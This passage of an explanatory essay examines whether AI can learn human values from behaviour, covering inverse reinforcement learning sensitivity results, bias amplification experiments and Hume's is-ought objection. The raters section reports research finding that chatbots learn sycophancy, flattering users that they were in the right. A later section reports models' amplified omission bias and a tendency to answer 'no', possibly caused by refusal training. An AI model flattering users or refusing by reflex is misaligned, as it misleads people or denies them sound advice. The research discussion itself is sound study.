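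The proof uses a demonstrator who is enormously more likely than the model predicts to take the actions recorded in the data, but behaves as the model predicts everywhere else. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since people's biases don't depend on which actions a data set records.

They also proved a reassuring result for models that are "strongly log-concave". Roughly, this means that once an action has lost appeal as some reward rises, it can't regain appeal as that reward rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. In that case,

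expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the true and assumed policies,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the model then halves the bound on the error in the reward. The condition isn't always true, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

The bounds can be very loose. For a demonstrator with the wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by

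2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)),

where γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* is the true one. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, γ̃ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.8, this comes to 50. For comparison, a model that gives a probability of 1% to something a person always does has a divergence of only ln 100 = 4.6. The formula shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but experiments have to show how big it is.

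Hong and colleagues' experiments were encouraging because small errors in the model of human behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They simulated short-sightedness and overconfidence in small grids, and then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They also recorded ten people playing the game. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards how these people played.

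However, the unknown reward in the game was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The assumed model also moved straight towards the right answer, while a psychologist revising a theory of human error doesn't know in advance which changes will make it more accurate.

### An error of one hundredth

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measured the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies. The distance ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite rankings, and almost any two rewards picked at random are about 0.5 apart. They then asked when a learner's inferred reward is guaranteed to be close to the true one.

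If the learner has the wrong discount factor γ, it can't guarantee any distance below 0.5, however small the error. In the returned wallet example, potential-based shaping left behaviour unchanged because the added terms cancelled, but they cancel for only one value of γ.

Suppose that a person discounts with γ = 0.89 and a learner assumes γ = 0.9. The person can walk past a lost wallet for a reward of 0, or pick it up and return it. Consider two possible rewards:

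- Picking it up earns 0 and returning it earns 1. With γ = 0.89, the total is 0.89 × 1 = 0.89.
- Picking it up earns 89 and returning it earns −99. With γ = 0.89, the total is 89 − 0.89 × 99 = 0.89.

Both rewards lead the person to return the wallet, and no observation of this person can distinguish them. With γ = 0.9, the first total is 0.9 but the second is 89 − 89.1 = −0.1, so a machine that uses the second reward with the learner's discount factor would walk past the wallet. With larger numbers, an even smaller error would cause the same reversal.

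The same thing happens if the learner is slightly wrong about what actions lead to. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A reward of 10 for success and −10 for failure then averages 0, the same as no reward at all. If the learner estimates a 60% success rate, the 10/−10 reward averages 2, while no reward still averages 0.

An error in β is harmless by this measure only when the whole reward can be rescaled. The error then multiplies every reward by the same number, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. In the example of the driver at the school, the whole reward couldn't be rescaled because the value of normal speed was fixed.

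Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between parameters. A very small reward and its negative are close by that measure, even though they lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the data, which is false in most real cases. Hong and colleagues had acknowledged both limitations.

This assumption explains much of the disagreement. If only the position of a landing pad is unknown, the second wallet reward isn't among the candidates, and a small error in γ has a small effect. A neural network reward can give any number to any step, so the candidates include rewards of that kind and no guarantee holds. The reward in the cooking game is closer to the neural network case.

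However, it is hard to imagine anyone who gains 89 points from picking up a wallet and loses 99 by returning it. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case, and they accept that ruling out strange rewards might restore some guarantees, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too. Neither paper shows how wrong a learner would typically be about real people's values. Skalse and Abate conclude that designers should use IRL cautiously and examine the rewards it produces, although the tools for examining them often work poorly.

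### Asking people, and watching them in other conditions

Defenders of reward learning can reply that it doesn't have to rely on one kind of evidence. Skalse and Abate themselves suggest combining IRL with other sources of data, and cite a 2018 system that learned Atari games from demonstrations and people's preferences.

Psychology is one such source. A researcher could give people the wrong change and later ask whether they noticed. Even a rough answer would help, because any estimate below 60% gives the right sign for the customer. Hong and colleagues note that Chan's team found that a learner that knows which irrationality a demonstrator has can sometimes infer even more than it could from a perfect demonstrator. But psychologists study biases one at a time, and a learner has to know which ones affect the behaviour it sees.

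The learner could also ask the customer whether she wants to return excess change. Her failure to notice coins doesn't affect her answer, but Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people's reports of their values change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Her answer is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it as well.

A small calculation shows what each kind of evidence could add. Suppose the learner considers only two explanations, both equally likely. In the first, she always notices the error and returns the money 30% of the time. In the second, she notices the error 40% of the time and returns the money in 75% of those cases. Watching her at the till can't separate the two, because she returns the money 30% of the time in both. Suppose also that 95% of people who fit the second explanation would say they want to return the money,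 as would 60% of those who fit the first, some of them to look good. If she says so, the probability of the second explanation rises from 50% to 95/(95 + 60) = 61%.

Now suppose the assistant points out the error before she leaves. This should make no difference to the first kind of customer, but the second kind will now return the money 75% of the time. If she returns it all three times this happens, the probability of the second explanation rises from 50% to 94%, even without using her answer. Changing the conditions removes the mistake that caused the confusion, while a statement only adds a second imperfect signal. Merker and colleagues applied the same idea by having their robot name a neglected feature.

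This works so well only because the learner started with just two explanations. If it also had to consider that the customer might want to keep the money but hate being caught, it would learn much less from seeing the customer return money three times in front of the assistant.

Some decisions reveal more than others even without an intervention. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions that trade one kind of mistake against another. A doctor who treats patients whenever the chance of illness exceeds 20% implies that missing an illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy person, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Decisions about patients who are clearly ill or clearly well would reveal almost nothing about this ratio, because nearly any doctor would make the same ones. The paper proves that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions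 are more uncertain, and that under certain conditions a learner can identify them exactly even if the person doesn't decide optimally. Learning one trade-off from single decisions is a much narrower problem than inferring a whole reward function from a sequence of actions.

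## Do prejudice and selfishness pass from the people observed to the machine?

A learner that correctly infers a shoplifter's motives learns to steal, because the shoplifter steals on purpose. The customer who didn't notice the extra change, by contrast, kept it by mistake and would have wanted to return it.

Arnold and colleagues illustrated this with an imaginary shop that sells one trinket. The trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the shopper, who can buy it, steal it or leave without it. Buying it earns 60 − 30 = 30 points, and being caught stealing loses 100. If a thief who is caught still gets the value of the trinket, as the paper's list of rewards implies, stealing earns 60 − 100p points on average, where p is the chance of being caught. Stealing then beats buying when p is below 30%. If the thief has to hand the trinket back, stealing earns 60(1 − p) − 100p points on average and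 beats buying only when p is below about 19%.

A learner that watches such shoppers could infer their reward function exactly. It would find that they like trinkets and money, dislike punishment, and have no aversion to theft itself. A machine with this reward function would pay in a well-guarded shop and steal in a badly guarded one. Arnold and colleagues accept that any system that learns morality by observation has this problem. Their particular objection to IRL is that its opacity makes the machine hard to retrain by other means, such as talking to it.

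Most real shoppers pay. If 30% steal, a machine that copies their frequencies will steal 30% of the time. A machine that treats them as one Boltzmann-rational person will infer that buying is better, and if it always takes the better option, it will never steal. But if 60% of shoppers steal, this second machine will infer that stealing is better and steal every time. Learning can therefore copy a fault, remove it or make it worse. Arnold and colleagues had no data on which happens in practice.

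### Quick choices and slower ones

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether a system learns more prejudice from people who choose in a hurry. In their model, a person who values an item at u picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−u)) if it comes from someone in their own group. If it comes from an outsider, u shrinks to u(1 − b), where b is larger for hasty choices. For an item with u = 2, the own-group probability is 88%. The outsider's item gets 82% if b = 0.25 and 73% if b = 0.5, although the person values both items equally. (The formula misbehaves for items people dislike. When u is negative, the same b makes the outsider's item more attractive.)

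Participants chose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a real review and a randomly chosen name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. To vary time pressure, the researchers gave some participants five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, and others 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes. The first experiment had 981 participants from across the United States, and the second had 753 white men.

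The team then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. Both used ten inputs, including the race and gender of the recommender and of the person choosing. The team tested both algorithms on the same people, whose choices it had kept out of the training data.

| Experiment and condition | Own-group advantage in people's choices (percentage points) | Own-group advantage in the algorithm's ranking (places) |
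|---|---|---|
| First, unhurried | 1.4 | about 1 |
| First, rushed | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Second, unhurried | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Second, rushed | 0.5 | 3.3 |

The first experiment fits the theory well. The second is harder to interpret. Neither figure for the white men's own choices differs significantly from zero, yet both algorithms trained on those choices favoured the men's own group. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes much of the random variation that hides a small bias. Ranking also magnifies small differences. If ten films' predicted chances of being picked are spaced 0.1 points apart, lowering one film's chance by half a point moves it down about five places.

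This explains how an algorithm can have a visible bias when the people it learned from don't. It doesn't explain why the algorithm trained on rushed choices was the more biased one in the second experiment, since the rushed men were, if anything, slightly less biased than the others. That difference between the algorithms may be chance. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) described a larger rerun with two experiments of 1,600 white men each, one of which cuts the rushed condition to one minute. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results. The smallest difference between rushed and unhurried choices that each experiment could reliably detect is listed as 2.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.7-point difference found in the original first experiment.

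Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook. They asked 662 American users to share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each post by a person in the first 60 items of their News Feed. Posts by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than equally wanted posts by friends of other races. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. They detected no bias in Facebook's friend suggestions in either country. In a separate survey of 300 people, users said they think harder about adding a friend than about reacting to a post.

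The theory predicts this pattern, but the two Facebook systems differ in many other ways, and outsiders don't know how either works. The measures also differed, since users said how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar each suggested friend was. The audit is weaker evidence than the lab experiment that haste matters, but stronger evidence that a bias of this kind exists in a system that billions of people use.

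### People who know they are teaching a machine

The film choosers did not know that an algorithm would learn from them. People who do know may behave differently, and not always worse. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

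The analysis covered 213 people, who each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6. The researchers told 110 of them that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. These players rejected more offers of $3 or less than the other 103 did. The difference was about 0.36 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistic. The two groups did not differ on offers of $4 or more. In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only strangers would meet the AI, so they weren't just preparing a better deal for themselves.

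The sacrifice was tiny, though, because each player received a bonus of only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round came up, or 0.6 cents on average. It is an open question how much people would give up for fairness when more money is at stake.

The same researchers extended the work to five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed their play to teach the AI fairness, whether or not they stood to benefit. Those who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers when they came back, even after learning that nobody would use their new answers for training. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

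Observation changed the players' behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn what people value from what they do. A learner trained on the informed players' choices would overestimate how much people reject unfairness when nobody is recording them. This makes the data bad for a descriptive model of bargaining, but it may be better than data on ordinary behaviour for building a fair negotiator.

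Demonstrators can also teach bad behaviour on purpose. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to make racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

Most people whose behaviour trains AI today fall between these cases, since they agreed to it without much thought. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, let players choose whether to contribute their answers and whether to read how an AI would use them. Most agreed to contribute and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers. Longer explanations had no more effect than short ones. Some of the difference between readers and non-readers may come from the kind of person who reads such notices, since players chose whether to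 read. Either way, the training data mixes two kinds of behaviour, with no record of which is which unless the developer keeps one.

### How a tilt of 3 points became one of 15

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) first measured a small human bias. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. The network classified new groups of faces as "more sad" 65% of the time.

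They suspected that noise in the human answers was the cause. They had already trained the network on the true answers to check that it could do the task. They then retrained it on two new sets of labels with the same small bias, one set nearly accurate and the other random.

| Training labels | Labels that were correct | Tilt towards "sad" in the labels | Tilt in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
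| True answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers, slightly more of them "sad" | 50% | 3 | 50 |

In the last row, the labels have nothing to do with the faces and 53% of the labels are "sad", so the best a network can do is answer "sad" every time. It would then match 53% of the labels and have a tilt of 50 points. When the labels are nearly always right, the faces predict the answer and the network gains almost nothing by favouring one answer. People's answers fall between these extremes.

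The network trained on people was also slightly more accurate than they were, at 66% against 63%, so someone who checked only its accuracy would have called it an improvement. But more of its mistakes went in the same direction.

The bias in this experiment was an error of perception, and the researchers knew the right answers. No comparable set of answers exists for generosity. But the mechanism doesn't depend on faces. Moral behaviour is noisy, and when a machine is designed to predict it as accurately as possible, choosing the more common response whenever it can't tell cases apart improves its accuracy in the same way.

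### From the machine back to people

Glickman and Sharot then had 50 new people judge groups of faces alongside the biased network. On each trial, participants gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change their mind. When the two answers differed, participants switched 33% of the time. Their first answers also shifted, from judging 50% of the groups sad before they worked with the network to 61% in the last block of trials with it.

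The researchers repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. Those who had studied other people's answers were no more biased than the people they had studied, and the 50 further participants who worked with these answers did not drift significantly. Part of the difference came from whether participants believed they were dealing with a person or an AI. They ended at about 55% both when they worked with the network but believed it was a person and when they saw a person's answers but believed an AI had given them.

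Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but the experiment covers only one round of it. Nobody retrained the network on the answers of the people it had influenced. Those answers would have been more biased than the original training data, so a second round could plausibly have increased the bias further. How far it would go is unknown, since people also correct themselves. The first group, unaided, answered "sad" 57% of the time in their first 25 trials and 52% after that.

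People can also learn good habits from a machine. In another task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of the dots in a moving cloud were heading to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. One that overstated the percentage by 25 points shifted their estimates by about 2 points. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

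Another experiment dealt more directly with prejudice. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time. Glickman and Sharot had 100 participants pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from sets of six faces, before and after viewing either the generated managers or abstract patterns. Those who saw the managers chose white men more often afterwards, but those who saw the patterns did not.

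The Facebook data contain hints of a similar loop. For 104 American users, friends of their own race wrote 45% of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten that Facebook showed them and 60% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. Agan and colleagues call this a double penalty, because users make biased choices from a list that is already biased. These figures come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether the gap grows.

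### Raters and the other sources of a chatbot's bias

The people who rate chatbot answers have measurable biases. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the assertiveness of answers and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the improvement in reward during training came from longer answers, mainly because reward models had learned a preference for length from the data.

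*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. The study found that flattering answers were common across leading chatbots and could make people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, yet people trusted and preferred them. If developers train on such preferences, a chatbot will learn to tell people that they were in the right. Feedback from users is probably a greater risk than feedback from paid raters, because a rater who reads about a stranger's quarrel may be less easily flattered than the person who had it.

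The formula for reward training from the discussion of reward models shows how much of a chatbot's leaning could come from raters. For two kinds of answer, such as agreeing and disagreeing with the user, it becomes

odds after training = odds before training × (odds among raters)^β,

where β is the strength with which training follows the reward. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and raters prefer agreement 53% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 53% of the time, an exact copy of the raters. With β = 10, it agrees 77% of the time. With β = 0.5, the raters' tilt shrinks to 51.5%. Strong training therefore exaggerates whatever most raters prefer, and it nearly eliminates what most of them reject. A preference that only 30% of raters share would survive in about 0.02% of answers at β = 10.

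Now suppose the starting model already agrees 70% of the time. With β = 1 and the same raters, the trained model agrees 72% of the time, and almost none of that excess comes from the raters. An auditor who saw only the finished chatbot might blame them for all of it. The Llama and Gemma experiments described earlier, where some values came with the pretrained model, are a real case of this kind. (The formula describes ideal training, and real training only approximates it.)

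Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tried to find the source of omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing over harm that results from acting. They gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and to a representative US sample of 285 people. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. Most models, unlike the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant acting. But in dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people.

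Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning, and their results suggested that both biases arise when developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot. But that stage includes example answers and rules about caution as well as raters' choices, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The leaning towards "no" can't be a simple copy of how people judge dilemmas, since the people didn't have it. A plausible guess is that training chatbots to refuse harmful requests also makes them answer "no" more often to moral questions.

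### What reduces the bias?

Designers can choose better demonstrators. In the cooking game, the agent that learned only from altruistic traces assigned the highest value to sharing. With the faces, correct labels reduced the network's bias to 1 point. In both cases, the researchers had a standard for selecting the data: where an onion ended up in the game, and the true average expression for the faces. A designer who could sort moral behaviour this reliably would already know much of what the machine was supposed to learn. Still, sorting behaviour can be easier than writing rules for it, as when a shop excludes recordings of theft without needing a theory of property.

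The most directly tested remedy is training on unhurried choices. In the film experiments, this reduced the own-group advantage in the ranking by about 60% in the first experiment and 40% in the second, compared with training on rushed choices.

Slowing people down may not always make them fairer. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some players trained an AI that would later respond to proposals, including their own. A calculating player would accept unfair offers, to collect the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. Players rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues infer that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. They assume that deliberation is selfish, but a person could also think carefully and reject an unfair offer on principle. If Treiman and colleagues are right, giving people time to think might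 make them less fair in some tasks, even if it reduces prejudice in others.

Another option is to keep the quick choices and correct for the bias in them. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that algorithms should infer people's mental states and not just predict their behaviour, because people can click without thinking. Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users how much they want each item, learning which kinds of item people click less than their answers would predict, and moving those items up the ranking. The platform wouldn't have to specify in advance which groups matter.

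If there are no survey answers, Agan and colleagues suggest comparing two behaviours, one more automatic than the other. Suppose own-group posts attract 6 points more clicks and 4 points more comments. If clicking is 1.5 times as prone to bias as commenting, automatic bias accounts for both gaps, and users have no real preference for their own group. If clicking is twice as prone, bias accounts for 4 points of the clicks and 2 of the comments, leaving a real preference of 2 points. The correction therefore depends heavily on this ratio, which the platform would have to estimate from surveys. Agan and colleagues did not test either method.

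*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal to change the people as well as the data. Algorithms would act as thought partners that help people make choices they would stand by after reflection. Participants in the moving-dots task underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them, so such a partner would need to be very accurate. Otherwise, people might come to endorse its biases as their own.

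Even a system that has inherited a prejudice may be easier to examine than the people it learned from. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors*, argue that algorithms require a specificity that human decisions rarely allow, which can help expose discrimination. An auditor could give the film-ranking algorithm the same review twice, once with each name, and check whether the film's rank changes. This test is harder to run on a person, who would remember the first review.

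## How could a learner tell a bias from a value?

Calling something a bias means saying that it departs from a standard. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, the standard was the true average expression. For the customer who overlooked the extra change, it was what she wanted to do. But people who knowingly favour their own group may not be mistaken about the facts or their own wishes. Calling their behaviour a bias requires some other standard, which a record of the behaviour doesn't contain.

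In an invented town where nearly all the managers are northerners, managers chose between a northerner and an equally qualified southerner 1,000 times and hired the northerner 700 times. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that being a northerner is worth ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to a manager. The designer could call this number loyalty, which the managers value, or prejudice, which distorts their judgement of ability. Both descriptions predict the same decisions, and the theorem on planners and rewards implies that more hiring records wouldn't separate them. Even if the learner could read the managers' minds and found that they sincerely want to hire northerners, it would still be an open question whether a machine that screens applicants should do the same.

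Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had built a tool to review job applicants' résumés, then abandoned it after realising that the tool's data came mostly from men and its predictions favoured them. Amazon could recognise this as a fault because it already believed that a recruiting tool shouldn't favour men.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads this as a point about logic. The conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything substantial that its premises lack, so "managers here hire northerners" does not by itself entail "managers ought to hire northerners".

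There are trivial exceptions. For example, "few people tell the truth" implies that either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical. But the argument would still be valid if any other claim replaced "deception is ethical", so its validity doesn't depend on the moral claim.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, turned Hume's point against machines that learn ethics by imitation, whether they imitate people's conduct, preferences or stated opinions. Their objection amounts to this argument:

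1. Records of what people do, choose and say contain only descriptions.
2. Descriptions alone can't justify a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.
3. A machine that learns ethics by imitation has only such records to justify its conclusions.
4. Therefore, nothing justifies its conclusions about what it ought to do.

The conclusion is about justification, so a machine that imitates people may still behave well. Kim and colleagues mention a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They suggest that the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" that jostles people on a crowded New York street.

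Premise 1 holds even when the records include moral talk. The statement "many people think lying is wrong" describes those people and, unlike "lying is wrong", is not a moral claim. A recording labelled "theft" may contain a moral judgement, but that judgement comes from whoever wrote the label.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) also argues for Hume's gap, on the grounds that a rater's choice between two answers may express an ethical commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding. This argument conflates two problems. Whether the choice expressed a commitment or a whim is a question of fact, and asking the rater again a week later would help to answer it. Hume's gap concerns whether a sincere commitment is a good one.

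Premise 2 is true as a matter of logic, but adding a definition can sometimes make an inference valid when logic alone does not. Pigden's example is "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife", which becomes logically valid once we add what "bachelor" means. If moral words had similar definitions, facts could settle moral questions. Hume defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator a feeling of approval, and Pigden reads him as meaning a spectator who is well informed and has no personal stake. The later philosopher G. E. Moore thought that "good" could not be defined, and called attempts to define it the naturalistic fallacy. Kim and colleagues borrow Moore's label, but their argument needs Premise 2 to be true only as a matter of logic.

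Premise 3 is the easiest to reject, because a designer can add a moral premise such as "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues accept that this would make the argument valid but think the added premise is a bad one. Most people cheat a little, and people don't want to have all the values they observe in others. This is a good reason not to copy conduct, but it is less persuasive against a machine that also learns what people wish they and others would do, since the wish not to be like a cheat is also one of our values.

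Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) present a later version of the objection in *Taking Principles Seriously*, where they ask what facts could justify the premise that machines ought to imitate us. But one could ask a similar question about every moral principle. They prefer principles supported by ethical theory, such as the principle that a person's reasons for an act must be consistent with everyone acting on the same reasons, but say they don't attempt to defend their chosen principles in detail. So the objection allows learning from behaviour, provided that designers also state and defend a moral premise. Defenders of value learning have proposed several such premises.

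### Serving preferences without copying conduct

In his 2017 TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell accepted that people behave badly but argued that a robot that learns by watching them doesn't have to copy them. It has no objective of its own, it might help a person resist a bad impulse, and it must respect everybody's preferences as well as its user's. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an essay on his later book *Human Compatible*, lists his three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

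This answers the shoplifting example well. A machine that watched both the shoplifter and the shopkeeper would learn that she wants trinkets and he wants to be paid. It would have no reason to steal for her if stealing made things worse overall.

It doesn't settle the hiring case. Suppose the machine advises the managers, and both applicants want each job equally. Their preferences cancel out, so the manager's preference of 0.85 for the northerner decides the result. The machine then discriminates because it serves a manager who favours northerners, even though it has no such bias of its own. Other people's preferences could change the result. If four southerners each mind the decision by 0.2, their total of 0.8 is too small to outweigh the manager's preference, but a fifth would bring it to 1.0, which is enough. Even this sum is doubtful, because the Boltzmann formula measures each person's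 preferences relative to that person's own inconsistency, which leaves no common unit for adding them.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives further reasons not to take preferences at face value. Some preferences are malicious, and some are about how other people should live. People also adapt to deprivation. Southerners who have faced rejection for years may stop applying for good jobs, and a machine that watched them would conclude that they don't much want those jobs and so underestimate how much the discrimination harms them.

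Russell's machine therefore needs rules about whose preferences count, how to compare them and which ones to leave out. If the designer leaves out the managers' preference for northerners because it is unfair, the judgement that it is unfair comes from the designer.

### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to learn what people would want under better conditions. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Philosophers had already argued, in full-information theories, that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts.

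Some managers might prefer northerners because they falsely believe that southerners are less reliable, and better information would remove that part of the preference. Others might enjoy working with people like themselves. If the false belief accounts for 0.5 of the 0.85 and enjoyment for the other 0.35, correcting the belief would reduce the share of northerners hired from 70% to exp(0.35)/(1 + exp(0.35)) = 59%, so a perfectly informed manager would still discriminate. Gabriel, following Hume, makes the more general point that full information and skill at pursuing one's goals are compatible with any goal, including harming others.

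Making the managers more consistent has a similar limit. Suppose a manager says he hires on ability alone but doesn't. He could become consistent by hiring impartially, or by admitting that he also values loyalty. The designer has to decide which change counts as the improvement.

A more demanding procedure might work better. It could ask what each manager would want after vividly imagining a southerner's life, which might well change his mind. But vividly imagining northerners' hardships might also make him more loyal to them. A designer who includes only the first exercise has already decided that impartiality matters more than loyalty. Gabriel calls such a procedure a "corrective lens" and notes that it takes the approach beyond strict empiricism.

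Some philosophers use a more demanding definition of rationality, under which a fully rational person couldn't have worthless or cruel goals. This definition would exclude the managers' preference if we agreed that the preference was irrational in this sense. But Gabriel observes that philosophers disagree about whether rationality applies to goals at all, and about which goals it would require.

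Idealisation also needs predictions about people in conditions that nobody has observed. Agan and colleagues proposed a modest version of idealisation, using Facebook users' survey answers to correct for their clicks. Those answers could be collected, but nobody can survey the managers as they would be with full information. Both cases require the designer to accept a similar moral premise, that a person's more considered preferences deserve priority over their less considered ones.

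### Blame, apology and regret

A learner can also observe how people react to conduct, such as by blaming, apologising, making excuses or expressing regret. These reactions are evidence of the standards people hold, including standards they often break. Arnold and colleagues noted that blame and praise also depend partly on what the person would have done in other circumstances. A learner that recorded only who got the job would miss all of this.

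Imagine someone shows a manager that he hired northerners in 70% of these decisions. If he is embarrassed and changes how he hires, we have good reason to call the earlier pattern a bias by his own standard. If he defends it as loyalty, it looks more like a value. Psychologists use the term "bounded ethicality" for unconscious influences that lead people to act against their own moral beliefs. Kim and colleagues discuss this research, including work on favouritism towards one's own group and unintended discrimination in hiring.

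Of the four replies, this one comes closest to showing how a learner could tell a bias from a value by observation. The evidence is imperfect, though, because an embarrassed manager may only fear a lawsuit. Kim and colleagues also cite research showing that people rationalise their conduct afterwards, forget moral rules after cheating, and judge an action more harshly when they dislike its outcome. Several of these problems are ordinary errors, which a learner could reduce by comparing private remarks with public ones, or reactions before the outcome is known with reactions after.

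The problem is harder if the town approves of what its managers do. Northerners might blame a manager for disloyalty if he hires a southerner, and he might apologise. A learner would then correctly infer that favouring northerners is the local standard. The rejected southerners would presumably object, but someone has to decide how much their blame counts. Hume would discount the judgments of people with a personal stake, but almost everyone in this town has one.

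In a footnote to *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) raise this possibility and ask how to design technology when a whole society is morally mistaken. They mention the philosopher Allen Buchanan's suggestion that some institutions and social practices make such mistakes less likely. A town with a free press and southern judges would probably provide more trustworthy evidence about blame than one where southerners can't complain safely. But this again requires judging which conditions make moral opinion trustworthy.

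### Principles that people could agree on

Gabriel concludes that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices. He thinks designers should look for a fair way to choose principles, and he considers three. He doesn't think they should look for the true moral theory and build it in, because people would reasonably disagree about it and some would end up imposing their values on the rest.

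One approach is to look for principles that people with different moral outlooks already share, such as human rights. A right to equal treatment at work would settle the hiring case, if people agreed on what it required. But Gabriel warns that shared words like "fairness" can hide serious disagreement, and that rights to be free from harm have wider support than rights to be given something.

Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Suppose that 80% of the town's applicants are northerners, that equally qualified applicants compete in random pairs, and that managers choose evenly within each group. A northerner then gets the job 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54% of the time, and a southerner gets it 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34% of the time. Under impartial hiring, everyone's chance is 50%. Someone behind the veil who cared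 only about her average chance would be indifferent between the two systems, because 0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 34% is also 50%. Someone who wanted to protect whoever is worst off would choose impartial hiring. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. That is plausible, but it depends on how they treat risk, which the hiring records don't reveal.

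The remaining option is to combine people's views by voting or some other rule. If northerners vote for their own advantage, southerners lose. Kim and colleagues give a historical example in which delegates in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

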